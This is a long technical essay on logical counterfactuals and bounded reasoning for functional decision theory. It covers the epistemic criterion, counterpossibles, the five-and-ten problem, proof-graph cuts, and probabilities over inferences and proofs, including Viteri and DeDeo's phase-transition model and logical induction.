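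Soares and Fallenstein had admitted the same gap three years earlier. They did not know how to represent logical relations in a graph, or how a change to one node should spread to the others. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even if it were disguised or written in another programming language. The graph would also have to show partial dependence, since an opponent might do what the agent does 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise.

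Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, treats this gap as one of the main challenges for functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, replies that the problem is philosophical and probably has no solution. jessicata argues that there is no fact about what would follow if a program returned something other than what it does, and that the theory is ill-defined because it needs such facts.

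### Impossible suppositions

Counterpossibles are conditionals that start from something impossible. The standard theory of conditionals, due to Stalnaker and Lewis, counts them all as true. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, give the example of Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. The standard theory implies that if he had succeeded, sick children in Afghanistan would have recovered.

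This would lead to bad decisions. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that searches for proofs of the form "if the program chooses this, the outcome is that" and recommends the choice with the best provable outcome. Suppose the options High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program always chooses Low. Since one can prove that the program doesn't choose Med, one can also prove, by explosion, that if it chose Med, the outcome would be 3. If the procedure examines Med before High, it recommends Med.

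Huang and Wen avoid explosion by adding worlds where a contradiction can be true without everything else being true. They separate these from worlds that obey classical logic but break other necessary truths, such as one where gold has atomic number 50, so suppositions about gold can still use classical logic. But the modeller has to supply the function that selects which worlds matter for each supposition. A decision theorist using this logic would still need to know which worlds to select, which is much the same problem as finding G.

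### The epistemic criterion

DragonGod proposes to let an agent's own ignorance determine which suppositions it can make. According to the epistemic criterion, a logical counterfactual is valid for an agent if and only if the agent does not explicitly know that the supposition is false. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Supposing a statement should change only the statements that directly depend on it. This is the requirement of local change.
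2. Supposing a false statement should not let the agent derive whatever it likes. This is the requirement of resistance to explosion.
3. The full derivation graph does not meet these requirements. If 2 + 2 were 5, then 3 + 4, which is 3 + 2 + 2, would be 8, and similar rewriting would change nearly every other sum. One could change the axioms to fit, but the system would no longer be arithmetic. If one kept the axioms, they would contradict the supposition, and everything would follow.
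4. The agent's own graph contains only the inferences it has recognised. If it supposes that 3871 is prime, it can draw a few conclusions and has no reason to change anything else. The change is therefore local.
5. To derive everything, the agent would need both the supposition and its negation. It does not know the negation, and if it learns it, it withdraws the supposition.
6. An agent does not know what it will decide until it has decided, so until then it can suppose each possible output in turn.

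DragonGod notes an exception to step 3: if the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, one can suppose it without changing them.

The criterion does not describe what would really happen if arithmetic were different, so it avoids jessicata's objection. But two agents with different graphs can then give different answers to the same question without either being mistaken. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026) also make counterfactuals depend on the agent, but their counterfactuals concern actions. In their account, an agent could have done otherwise only if it could have carried out a suitable series of steps, given what it observed and the resources it had.

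The choice between the twins illustrates the criterion. Let f be the function and x its input. The agent starts with "my action is f(x)", "my twin's action is f(x)", and the table of payoffs.

| Supposition | My action | Twin's action | My payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| f(x) = defect | Defect | Defect | 1 |

The agent adds the first supposition, uses the inferences it holds to derive the payoff, and withdraws the supposition before trying the second. It then cooperates. It now knows that "f(x) = defect" is false, so the criterion no longer allows that supposition.

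The result depends on the agent having noticed that its twin also computes f(x). If it had not, it could infer nothing about the twin from supposing "f(x) = defect", and the causal argument for defecting would apply. The criterion would allow the same two suppositions in either case.

### Hidden contradictions

DragonGod describes a valid supposition in three ways: it is consistent with what the agent knows, the agent considers it possible, and the agent does not explicitly know it to be false. A supposition can meet the third description but not the first. For example, if an agent knows "if p, then q" and "not q" but has not concluded "not p", then p is inconsistent with what the agent knows, though the agent does not explicitly know that p is false.

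For example, suppose an agent holds the inference from "3871 is prime" to "2^3870 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3871". It has also calculated that the remainder is 2171, but it has not combined this result with the inference. It does not explicitly know that 3871 is not prime, so it can suppose that 3871 is prime. One step later it has derived that the remainder is 1, which contradicts its calculation, and if it reasons by the classical rules, it can now derive any statement.

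One could repair the criterion by strengthening it, but there is a limit to how much:

| Condition on "3871 is prime" | Agent that has calculated nothing | Agent with the unconnected remainder |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not marked it as false | Met | Met |
| No contradiction is reachable from it | Met | Not met |
| It is consistent with everything that follows from what the agent knows | Not met | Not met |

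The third condition is too strict because it excludes every hypothesis that the axioms refute, including those a bounded agent most needs to explore. The second condition is a reasonable compromise and is quick to check. The agent adds the hypothesis, runs forward chaining, and sees whether it reaches two statements it recognises as incompatible.

Even a hypothesis that passes may fail later, when the agent has drawn more inferences. Bunthut calls this "outthinking the counterfactual". It does no harm when the question is whether 3871 is prime, since the agent withdraws the hypothesis and has learned something. But an agent making a decision may rule out an option before it has compared the payoffs. This cannot happen if the agent learns its output only by finishing the comparison, but an agent that reasons about its own code may learn it sooner.

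### Bunthut's cut

Bunthut looked for suppositions that further reasoning could not undo. The construction uses Hobson's graph, in which a proof is a path from ⊤, the always-true statement. Denying a single statement in this graph achieves nothing, because any proof that went through the statement can go through its double negation instead. Bunthut therefore changes a whole set of statements at once:

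1. Choose the statement φ whose truth under the supposition is in question.
2. Find a set C, not containing φ, such that every proof of φ passes through at least one member of C. Leave out any members that C does not need.
3. For each member of C, suppose either that statement or its negation.
4. Block the steps that connect C to what one can prove without it, and add a direct step from ⊤ to each supposed statement.
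5. If the altered graph contains a proof of φ, then φ would be true under the supposition. If it contains a proof of "not φ", then φ would be false.

The format gives every step a single premise so that everything beyond the cut has to come through the cut. If a step could have several premises, it could combine one from beyond the cut with one from the near side, and Bunthut was not sure that the two sides would stay separate.

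Bunthut did not know how to start the construction from a single statement. A decision maker wants to suppose "f(x) = defect", but the construction needs a set C and a choice for each of its members, and many sets would work. If φ is far from ⊤, every proof of φ passes through some statement two steps away from φ and then through another one step away. Either group of statements could provide a cut, and the two cuts might give different answers. Bunthut hoped that the context of a decision would narrow the choice, and that someone could prove that the remaining cuts all give the same answer.

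A bounded agent already has something like a cut, because it has not yet found most of the ways around its supposition. DragonGod's proposal relies on this and so never has to choose C, but the cut lasts only until the agent finds a way around the supposition. Bunthut similarly argues that in a short search, a program will probably find the path from a supposition first if the supposition is closer to the conclusion than the axioms are.

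### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons about its own code can go wrong even in a trivial choice. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Write A for the amount it takes and U for the amount it ends up with. The agent knows its own program and the rules of the game, which simply give it whatever it takes. Its program works like this:

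- Search for a proof of a statement of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x is greater than y.
- If the search finds one, take $5.
- Otherwise, take $10.

One would expect the search to fail. But if it runs for long enough, the agent always takes $5. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a formal theory can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The argument has four steps:

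1. Suppose P is provable. Then the search finds a proof, and the agent takes $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because an agent that takes $5 gets $5. The second half is true as well, because "A = 10" is false and a false statement implies anything.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's theory can prove this, because the theory describes both the program and the game.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The search finds the proof, and the agent takes $5.

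Every statement in this argument is true, including P. The agent takes $5 because it has proved that taking $10 would yield nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent takes $5.

Making the agent less certain often does not help. If it is 95 percent sure that it is in this game, it can repeat the same argument on the assumption that it is. It might also think that it would take the other option only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and reject that option because of the damage. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally gives it some real evidence, but this can mislead because a random action may have different results from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard. An interviewer who can read the applicant's character may fail to predict a single random theft, but would never hire someone who steals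 as a policy.

According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), Löb's theorem holds for knowledge in a language with self-referential sentences if knowledge obeys the distribution axiom, the necessitation rule, and the principle that whoever knows something knows that they know it. An explicit knowledge graph offers some protection because the statements marked as known in a finite graph do not generally meet these conditions, so the theorem does not automatically apply to them. But provability in arithmetic does meet the corresponding conditions, and an agent that searches for proofs in arithmetic can find P and add it to its graph. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that giving up logical omniscience does not remove the problem.

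Suppose the agent has added P and also holds the ordinary inference from "A = 10" to "U = 10". The epistemic criterion still allows it to suppose that it takes $10, but that supposition now leads to both $0 and $10. The stricter condition that no contradiction be reachable makes the decision worse, because it rules out taking $10 and leaves only $5.

### Leaving out the agent's own program

The graph's edges suggest a way to avoid this problem. The inference from "A = 10" to "U = 10" depends only on the rules of the game, but the support for P includes a description of the agent's own program. If the agent leaves out that description when it compares its options, it can no longer prove that taking $10 would yield nothing.

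transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, tells a story that makes a similar suggestion. A delivery robot in the asteroid belt launches a pizza on a route that takes an hour, and the customer sues because a simulation shows a route of 15 minutes. The robot replies that its own simulation is more realistic because it includes the whole station and the robot's programming, and in such a simulation no launch on the short route can ever occur. The judge prefers the simple simulation. Other robots have tried using the full one for planning, but all it shows is a simulated robot starting another simulation.

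The same method lets an agent consider alternatives after it knows its choice. If the agent temporarily leaves out both its program and its knowledge of what it chose, it can follow its inferences from each option as before. A driver who has taken the slow road can still sensibly wonder whether the other would have been faster, although DragonGod accepts that all other outputs become invalid suppositions once the agent knows its choice.

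Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, gives mathematical examples of useful suppositions that everyone in the field knows to be false. Church and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide which statements of first-order logic are valid. If one could, another algorithm could decide whether any given program eventually stops. But it is false that an algorithm could then decide every question of arithmetic. By the epistemic criterion, neither counterfactual is valid for a mathematician who knows that first-order validity is undecidable. A graph can still distinguish them, because mathematicians hold an inference from the supposition to the first conclusion and can keep it after refuting the supposition. They hold no such inference to the second conclusion unless they use explosion. The criterion is therefore too strict as a general account of valid counterfactuals, though it may still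 be a useful rule for exploring open questions.

Leaving out the program also resembles causal surgery, which deletes the equation for the variable in question. In the example of the twins, the agent can keep "my action is f(x)" and "my twin's action is f(x)" while leaving out the definition of f. The agent then cannot deduce f(x) from these statements and the payoffs, so it can still make either supposition.

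But this works only if the agent already knows that its twin computes f. If the twin's program is obfuscated or written in another language, the agent has to compare the two programs to discover that they always agree. It needs the definition of f for this comparison, and that definition may also let it prove what f returns. So to work out the consequences of its options, the agent may need the same information it has to leave out to treat each option as possible.

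### Direction of dependence

People often infer a cause from its effect. Someone who sees wet streets may conclude that it has rained, but wetting the streets would not make it rain. An agent that compares its options by following every inference it holds can therefore conclude that an action would cause something when the action is only evidence for it.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which this mistake is expensive. An agent that trades shares believes there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. If there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse, she sends the agent a message demanding $100 million. The message explains all this.

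Suppose the agent receives the message and has not yet decided. It can validly infer that if it pays, there is no scandal, and that if it refuses, there is one. Both suppositions meet the epistemic criterion. Paying appears to cost $100 million and refusing $150 million, so the agent pays. But its payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. The costs look very different before any message arrives:

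| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | Message arrives, $100 million | No message, $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if asked | No message, $0 | Message arrives, $150 million | $0.6 million |

This is a serious problem for the claim that the criterion is enough for decisions, because every inference here is valid and neither supposition contradicts anything the agent knows. The requirement of local change should have prevented the error, since the scandal does not depend on the payment. But DragonGod's argument shows only that the agent changes few statements, which could still be the wrong ones.

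The best reply is to compare policies, as the table does, and leave "the message has arrived" out of the agent's starting points. The agent can then no longer infer from its decision whether there is a scandal. Soares and Fallenstein recommend choosing policies this way for other reasons. However, comparing policies does not help with the smoking gene, which involves no message. An agent that knows that most smokers have the gene may infer from "I smoke" that it probably has the gene. To disregard this inference, the agent has to know that smoking does not cause the gene, and an edge that records only an inference does not include that information.

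Logical relations often hold both ways, which makes the right direction harder to find. The agent can infer its twin's action from its own, and vice versa. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw two graphs for such a case, one for what they call the physical view and one for the logical view. In the physical graph, the shared source code determines both agents' policies, so changing one policy does not change the other. In the logical graph, which a functional decision theorist uses, the twin's policy depends on the agent's. Both graphs allow the same inferences between the two actions, so the agent cannot use those inferences to choose between the graphs.

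The direction of each edge could come from the order of discovery. A comment on *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* suggests running a theorem prover and drawing an edge to each statement from the premises of its first proof. An agent's graph could likewise have edges from the statements it learned first to those it inferred from them. But if the agent first learned what its twin did and then inferred what f returns, the edge would run from the twin's action to f's output, which is the wrong direction for the agent's decision.

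The post proves that any graph without cycles can give the correct answers about what would be true under each supposition only if those answers contain no "nontrivial cycle". In the simplest kind, supposing p would make q true and supposing q would make p true, but the two suppositions would lead to different answers about something else. The post leaves open whether the correct answers contain such cycles. If they do, no graph without cycles can serve as the G that functional decision theory needs.

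### Similar agents

Most agents that an agent meets are neither exact copies of it nor completely unrelated to it. The epistemic criterion allows an agent to suppose "f(x) = defect", but does not determine what a merely similar agent would then do.

If the opponent matches the agent's action 80 percent of the time, whatever the agent does, cooperating yields 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average and defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The agent should cooperate, as it should whenever the chance of a match is above 75 percent. But this calculation assumes that the opponent's action would change with the agent's. If the opponent merely happened to match the agent in 80 percent of past games, defecting would be better.

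Agents can also differ only in what they observe. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that run the same program. Each can pay $1 to volunteer, and if anyone does, everyone who has not volunteered gets $1 million. If all the agents have the same information, they all do the same thing, so volunteering only costs them money. But if each agent gets a different number from 1 to 1,000, a policy such as "volunteer only if your number is 1" has an expected payoff of about $999,000 for an agent that has not yet learned its number.

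However, the agent numbered 17 computes f(17) while the agent numbered 18 computes f(18), and it is unclear what supposing "f(17) = volunteer" implies about f(18). loops believes that an agent using Yudkowsky and Soares's formula would treat the two outputs as independent and never volunteer. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, but several policies are equally good here, and their theory does not specify how to choose between them.

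A defender of the epistemic criterion can reply that it was only meant to determine which suppositions are allowed. The consequences of a supposition depend on what the agent has inferred about others, and an agent that has worked out how a similar program would behave can add this to its graph. This reply is fair, but then the criterion is not a substitute for the graph that functional decision theory lacks.

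Agents can sometimes coordinate without such a graph by proving things about each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), a program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P is provable, each can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and they cooperate. Löb's theorem helps the agents here, although it costs the agent $5 in the five-and-ten problem. The two programs can be written differently, as long as each can prove what the other does.

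FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would gain more by defecting. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, December 2026) describes a variant that searches at the same time for a proof that favors cooperating and one that favors defecting, and acts on whichever it finds first. This variant cooperates with itself and defects against a program that always defects, but it still does not take advantage of one that always cooperates.

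## Degrees of belief on the graph

The marks "known" and "only considered" do not record degrees of confidence. An agent may have considered both "3871 is prime" and "the thousandth decimal digit of π is 7" without settling either, but it should not be equally confident of the two. It should give the second a probability of about 0.1. For the first, it can use the prime number theorem, as MacFie (2017) suggests in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*. According to the theorem, about one in 8.3 numbers near 3871 is prime. The agent has already ruled out 2, 3 and 5 as factors, which leaves 8 of every 30 numbers. The proportion of primes among these is about 30/(8 × 8.3), or 0.45.

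An agent can also be unsure of an inference. It may remember a rule only vaguely, or suspect a slip in a calculation.

### Weights on inferences

In a footnote to *Sketch Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals*, DragonGod suggests an optional weight for each edge. The weight of the edge from U to V is the probability the agent assigns to "V is a valid inference from U", which can differ greatly from the probability of V given U.

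Suppose a friend picks a whole number below 20 and calls it p. Let U be "p is prime" and V be "2^p − 1 is prime". A student vaguely remembers a theorem that V always follows from U, and gives this a probability of 0.2. If there is no such theorem, she expects V to be true for about 7 primes in 8. Her probability for V given U is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.9,

although the weight of her edge is only 0.2. Later she finds that 2^11 − 1 is 2047, which is 23 × 89. The weight drops to 0 because one counterexample is enough to make the inference invalid. But the other seven primes below 20 all work, so the probability of V given U only falls from 0.9 to 0.875.

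The weight can also be the larger number. Let U be "3871 is prime" and V be "3869 is prime". 3869 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so the agent gives V a probability of 0.45 too, and treats the two statements as independent. Suppose that any inference may use the axioms of arithmetic. If 3869 is prime, V follows from the axioms alone. If 3871 is composite, U contradicts the axioms, and V follows by explosion. The inference is invalid only if 3871 is prime and 3869 is not, which has a probability of 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25. The agent would therefore give the edge a weight of about 0.75, although it knows of no connection between the two numbers.

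So DragonGod's definition needs a restriction. The weight is informative only if it is the probability that a particular step is correct, and the agent could write that step down and check it.

### Entailment as a statement

Philosophers had considered uncertainty about what follows from what long before DragonGod's post. In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility in probability theory with what is possible as far as the person knows. On his approach, B must be at least as probable as A only once the person knows that A implies B. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, object that such proposals don't specify what the probabilities should be before the person knows about the implication.

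Daniel Garber went further in 1983 and gave entailment its own probability. He added a new statement E, "A entails B", for each pair of statements A and B, and treated it as a basic statement with no internal structure. To connect E with its intended meaning, he required that

P(A and B and E) = P(A and E).

The probability that A is true and entails B while B is false is zero. The probability of Garber's E is similar to DragonGod's edge weight, but E is a node.

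Garber wanted to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference. They were already certain of the shift, so in standard Bayesian theory it could not raise the probability of anything. On Garber's account, they learned that general relativity entails the shift. Suppose an astronomer gave the theory a probability of 0.2, the entailment 0.3, and both together 0.12. On learning of the entailment, he should raise the theory's probability to 0.12/0.3 = 0.4. With other numbers it can fall. If he had given both together 0.03, the theory's probability would have dropped to 0.1.

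The main objection is that Garber's agent is still omniscient about "and", "or", "not" and "if". It is certain of every tautology, including those that combine his new statements. If it is certain that it is Monday, and that the museum is closed if it is Monday, it must also be certain that the museum is closed, so Garber's model still can't represent the visitor who walks there anyway. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with exposing flaws in both Hacking's and Garber's proposals.

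### Probabilities on a finite set

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage asked how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, list two earlier replies. In one, the statistician I. J. Good imagines an assistant who withholds some information, so that a mathematical constant becomes an ordinary unknown number. The other drops the requirement that all logical combinations of statements with probabilities must have probabilities too.

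Gaifman's local probabilities, from 2004, are of this second kind. They cover only a finite set S of sentences, and a proof counts only if every line of it is in S. In essence, his axioms are the usual ones with this restriction. For any A and B in S:

1. P(A) is never negative.
2. If A has a proof inside S, then P(A) = 1.
3. If "not (A and B)" has a proof inside S, and "A or B" is in S, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

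Two equivalent sentences can have different probabilities if the proof that they are equivalent uses a sentence outside S. For example, let p be "3871 is prime" and q be "7742 has exactly four divisors". These are equivalent because 7742 is twice 3871, and doubling an odd number doubles its number of divisors. An agent may not have thought of this. Its first set, S₁, contains p, q, their negations, "p or not p", "q or not q", and the short proofs of the last two. The axioms require only that the probabilities of each statement and its negation add up to 1, so the agent can give p a probability of 0.45 and q a probability of 0.3.

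Now the agent works out the rule about doubling. It adds the proofs that p implies q and that q implies p, along with the two consequences "not (p and not q)" and "p or not q". By the second axiom, "p or not q" has probability 1. By the third, this probability is also the sum of those of p and "not q":

P(p) + P(not q) = 1.

But P(q) + P(not q) = 1 as well, so p and q must now have the same probability, though the axioms don't determine what that probability is. Finally, the agent divides 3871 by 7 and adds the proof that 3871 is not prime.

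| Set | What it adds | P(p) | P(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| S₂ | The proof that p and q are equivalent | 0.4, for example | The same as P(p) |
| S₃ | The proof that 3871 = 7 × 553 is not prime | 0 | 0 |

The agent has learned something at each stage without observing anything new about the world. The drawback is that probabilities that satisfy the axioms at one stage may violate them at the next, just because the agent has thought of another sentence.

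Local probabilities still overstate what some agents know. The student described earlier knows "101 × 103 = 10,403" and "a product of two whole numbers above 1 is not prime" but hasn't connected them. If someone asks her whether 10,403 is prime, her set contains every sentence of a very short proof, so Gaifman's second axiom requires her to be certain of the answer. One could adapt the axioms to count only proofs made up of inferences the agent holds. The student could then give "10,403 is not prime" any probability until she draws the inference.

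Seidenfeld and colleagues instead suggest letting people violate the axioms and measuring how badly they do so, by the rate at which someone betting against them could make a guaranteed profit.

### Which probability is best?

When the agent discovered that p and q are equivalent, it had to choose a common probability. MacFie argues that we can't use accuracy to find the best choice for a single mathematical question, since the most accurate answer is always the truth value. The most accurate probability for "3871 is prime" is 0, however little the agent has calculated. We can only judge a method for answering a whole class of questions, and we have to weigh its accuracy against the computation it needs.

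One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the truth value, where true counts as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. Take all the numbers near 3871 that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide, and compare three methods of estimating whether such a number is prime:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always answer 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Always answer 0.45 | 0.248 |
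| Divide by 7, then answer 0 if it divides exactly and 0.53 if it doesn't | 0.214 |

The third method takes one division per number and is clearly more accurate. Whether the added accuracy is worth the division depends on how the agent will use the answer. Savage made a similar point when he asked for a theory of probability that accounts for the effort of thinking.

The class is partly a matter of choice. If the agent treats 3871 simply as a number near 4000 that ends in 1, its chance of being prime is about 0.30 instead of 0.45. Both figures are accurate for their own class, though the 0.45 figure uses more of what the agent knows. For harder questions, it may be unclear which class is right. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has imagined a paper from around 2100 showing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999. MacFie points out that this probability would be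 partly subjective, because people can place the conjecture in different classes.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agent has a proof but might have made a mistake in it. If each step has a 0.001 probability of being wrong, independently of the others, then n steps are all correct with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls below one half at n = 693. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, trace this argument to David Hume and draw the odd conclusion that if confidence in a theorem came only from checking such a chain, people would have less reason to trust long proofs than to trust many ordinary beliefs.

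With an error rate of 0.01 per step, a chain of 100 steps contains at least one mistake with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.63. An agent can do much better by using its steps differently:

| Arrangement | Probability that every route contains a mistake |
|---|---|
| One chain of 100 steps | 0.63 |
| Two separate routes of 50 steps each | 0.16 |
| Two routes of 50 steps that share their first 25 | 0.26 |
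| Three separate routes of 33 steps each | 0.02 |

Each 50-step route has a probability of 0.395 of containing a mistake, so the probability that two independent routes both contain one is 0.395 × 0.395, or about 0.16. When the two routes share their first 25 steps, a mistake in those steps invalidates both.

Unlike a list of statements with probabilities, a graph shows whether two arguments for a theorem share a step, because it records what supports each known statement. But even two arguments with no step in common may not be independent, because a person who has misunderstood a definition is likely to make the same mistake in both.

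In a larger graph, the routes split and rejoin in many places, and the calculation can become very long. With 30 uncertain steps, there are more than a billion combinations of correct and incorrect steps. Kardeş and DeDeo (2025), in *Explaining Necessary Truths*, note that probabilistic reasoning in general involves counting such combinations, and that this problem belongs to a class harder than NP. An agent with limited time may therefore have to estimate how reliable its graph is.

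These figures are about proofs, and a theorem can be true even if every known proof of it contains a mistake. For example, Euler's formula for polyhedra is true: the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces of a solid such as a cube equals 2. Viteri and DeDeo mention that proofs of it contained gaps for a long time, and suggest that people overlooked the gaps because the result seemed so obviously right.

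### Forty-eight machine-checked proofs

Viteri and DeDeo asked whether the connections within real proofs could explain why mathematicians are so confident in them. They studied 48 proofs written for the proof checker Coq, ranging from Pythagoras' theorem to the Four Colour Theorem. They also drew networks by hand for five texts written for people: Euclid's *Elements*, Apollonius's *Conics*, Israel Herstein's textbook *Topics in Algebra*, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a recent paper by Orlik and Strauch. In each network, each node is a claim, linked to the claims it depends on. The Coq version of Euclid has nearly 400 steps for every numbered claim in the original. People presumably reason at some level of detail between the two.

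In the model, a simulated reader either believes or disbelieves each claim at any moment. The reader looks at one claim at a time and compares it with its neighbours, which include both its premises and the claims inferred from it. If most of the neighbours have the opposite status, the reader changes the claim to match them. Otherwise the reader changes it only with probability

e^(−2βD) / (1 + e^(−2βD)),

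where D is the number of neighbours that agree with the claim minus the number that disagree. The constant β measures how much the reader trusts each link, and corresponds to an error rate of 1/(1 + e^(2β)) per step.

For example, suppose the reader believes a claim with four neighbours. If the reader believes two neighbours and disbelieves the other two, D is 0, and the reader drops the claim half the time. If the reader believes three and disbelieves the fourth, D is 2, and the reader drops the claim about one time in 82 at an error rate of 10 percent, or one time in 9,802 at 1 percent.

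The reader starts by believing about three quarters of the claims, chosen at random, and then looks at each claim about ten times. The reader's degree of belief in a claim is the fraction of the time they believe it. Physicists use the same mathematics, the Ising model, to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up.

At an error rate of 50 percent, the links carry no information and the average degree of belief is 0.5. As the error rate falls, belief rises slowly at first, then sharply when the error rate is very roughly 10 percent. Viteri and DeDeo call this jump an epistemic phase transition. It happens because the number of paths between two claims can grow with path length as fast as the influence along each path weakens. A single chain has only one path between any two claims, so it has no such jump. Real proofs have many paths because they use the same results repeatedly. Most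 claims in the Coq proof of the Four Colour Theorem depend on about three others, but a few are used hundreds of times more often than the average.

At an error rate of 1 percent, the degree of belief in the final theorem was above 0.99 for 36 of the 48 Coq proofs, and above 0.999 for 21. The lowest was 0.932, for a proof about a method of finding greatest common divisors. The results for the five human texts are below, along with the probability that a single chain with the same number of steps would contain no mistake.

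| Text | Claims | Belief in the final theorem | Single chain without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid | 475 | Above 0.999 | 0.008 |
| Apollonius | 446 | Above 0.999 | 0.01 |
| Herstein | 280 | 0.957 | 0.06 |
| Orlik and Strauch | 61 | 0.951 | 0.54 |
| Wiles | 142 | 0.941 | 0.24 |

Viteri and DeDeo think Wiles's proof does less well partly because he doesn't mention every standard result each time he uses it, so the network lacks many links that an expert reader would supply.

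Proofs also contain modules, which are groups of claims with many links to each other and few to the rest. A reader can become confident of one module while still doubting the others. This may explain why mathematicians distinguish small, local errors from serious, global ones. An error in the middle of a module is usually easy to work around, because the claims near it have other support. An error at a bottleneck, where one claim connects two modules, can leave everything beyond it without support.

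### When more trust lowers certainty

In this model, a reader who believes a premise finds the conclusion linked to it more credible, and vice versa. Viteri and DeDeo call reasoning from conclusion to premise abductive. Trusting either direction more increases the reader's confidence in the theorem, but only up to a point.

With trust in the deductive direction fixed at 0.9, meaning an error rate of 10 percent, belief in the Four Colour Theorem climbed above 0.9 as trust in the abductive direction rose from 0.5. Belief began to fall at an abductive trust of about 0.99, and at 0.9999 it was below 0.9 again. A reader who relies that heavily on conclusions will, after any moment of doubt about the theorem, start doubting the claims that support it, and the axioms have too little influence to stop the doubt from spreading. With too much trust in the deductive direction, a single doubt about an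 early step instead spreads to everything that depends on it.

### What the model assumes

Several features of the model make it a poor guide to how confident a person should be. In a knowledge graph, an inference with two premises gives no support if one of them is false. In this model, each premise influences the conclusion separately, so a reader who believes one premise finds the conclusion more credible even while rejecting the other. Viteri and DeDeo intend this because they want to model fallible readers, not correct logic.

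A deeper problem is that the rule treats belief and disbelief alike. If we swapped "believed" and "disbelieved" throughout the network, the reader would follow the same steps. The links can therefore make the reader certain, but whether the reader becomes certain that the theorem is true or that it is false depends on the initial bias towards belief. With an error rate of 1 percent, a reader who starts out 90 percent confident of each claim ends up about 99 percent confident. If the initial confidence is close to 50 percent, some modules can settle into disbelief, and sometimes the whole network does.

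For the same reason, a reader in the model might be just as confident of a flawed proof. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a theorem with a logical error may have many reasonable-looking consequences, and that a collection of flawed proofs would be needed to find out whether their structure differs. The results therefore offer a possible explanation of why people feel sure of a proof despite Hume's calculation, but they don't refute that calculation, which concerns the probability that the proof is correct.

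The study also didn't measure anyone's beliefs. The error rates and the initial bias are assumptions, and Viteri and DeDeo say they didn't choose the updating rule to match the details of a psychological process. Later work by Kardeş and DeDeo doesn't measure people's beliefs either. It examines how people explain mathematical facts, using the language model GPT-4o in place of human subjects.

### Logical induction

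Logical induction, a method by Garrabrant and colleagues, assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day, without using a graph. Like the explicit knowledge graph, it is meant to separate what a reasoner already knows from what it could work out. Most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count when the row of ones is long. To make this separation, the reasoner has to write down its beliefs each day as a finite list of sentences with their probabilities.

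The usual argument for the axioms of probability is that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. In mathematics this standard is too strict. Suppose an agent pays 45 cents for a bet that returns $1 if 3871 is prime. Anyone who knows that 3871 = 7 × 553 can sell the agent this bet and keep the 45 cents without risk. To avoid all such losses, the agent would have to be logically omniscient.

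Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard by limiting how much computation the opponents can do. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The opponents are traders who buy and sell these shares using strategies that an efficient program can produce. The probabilities form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

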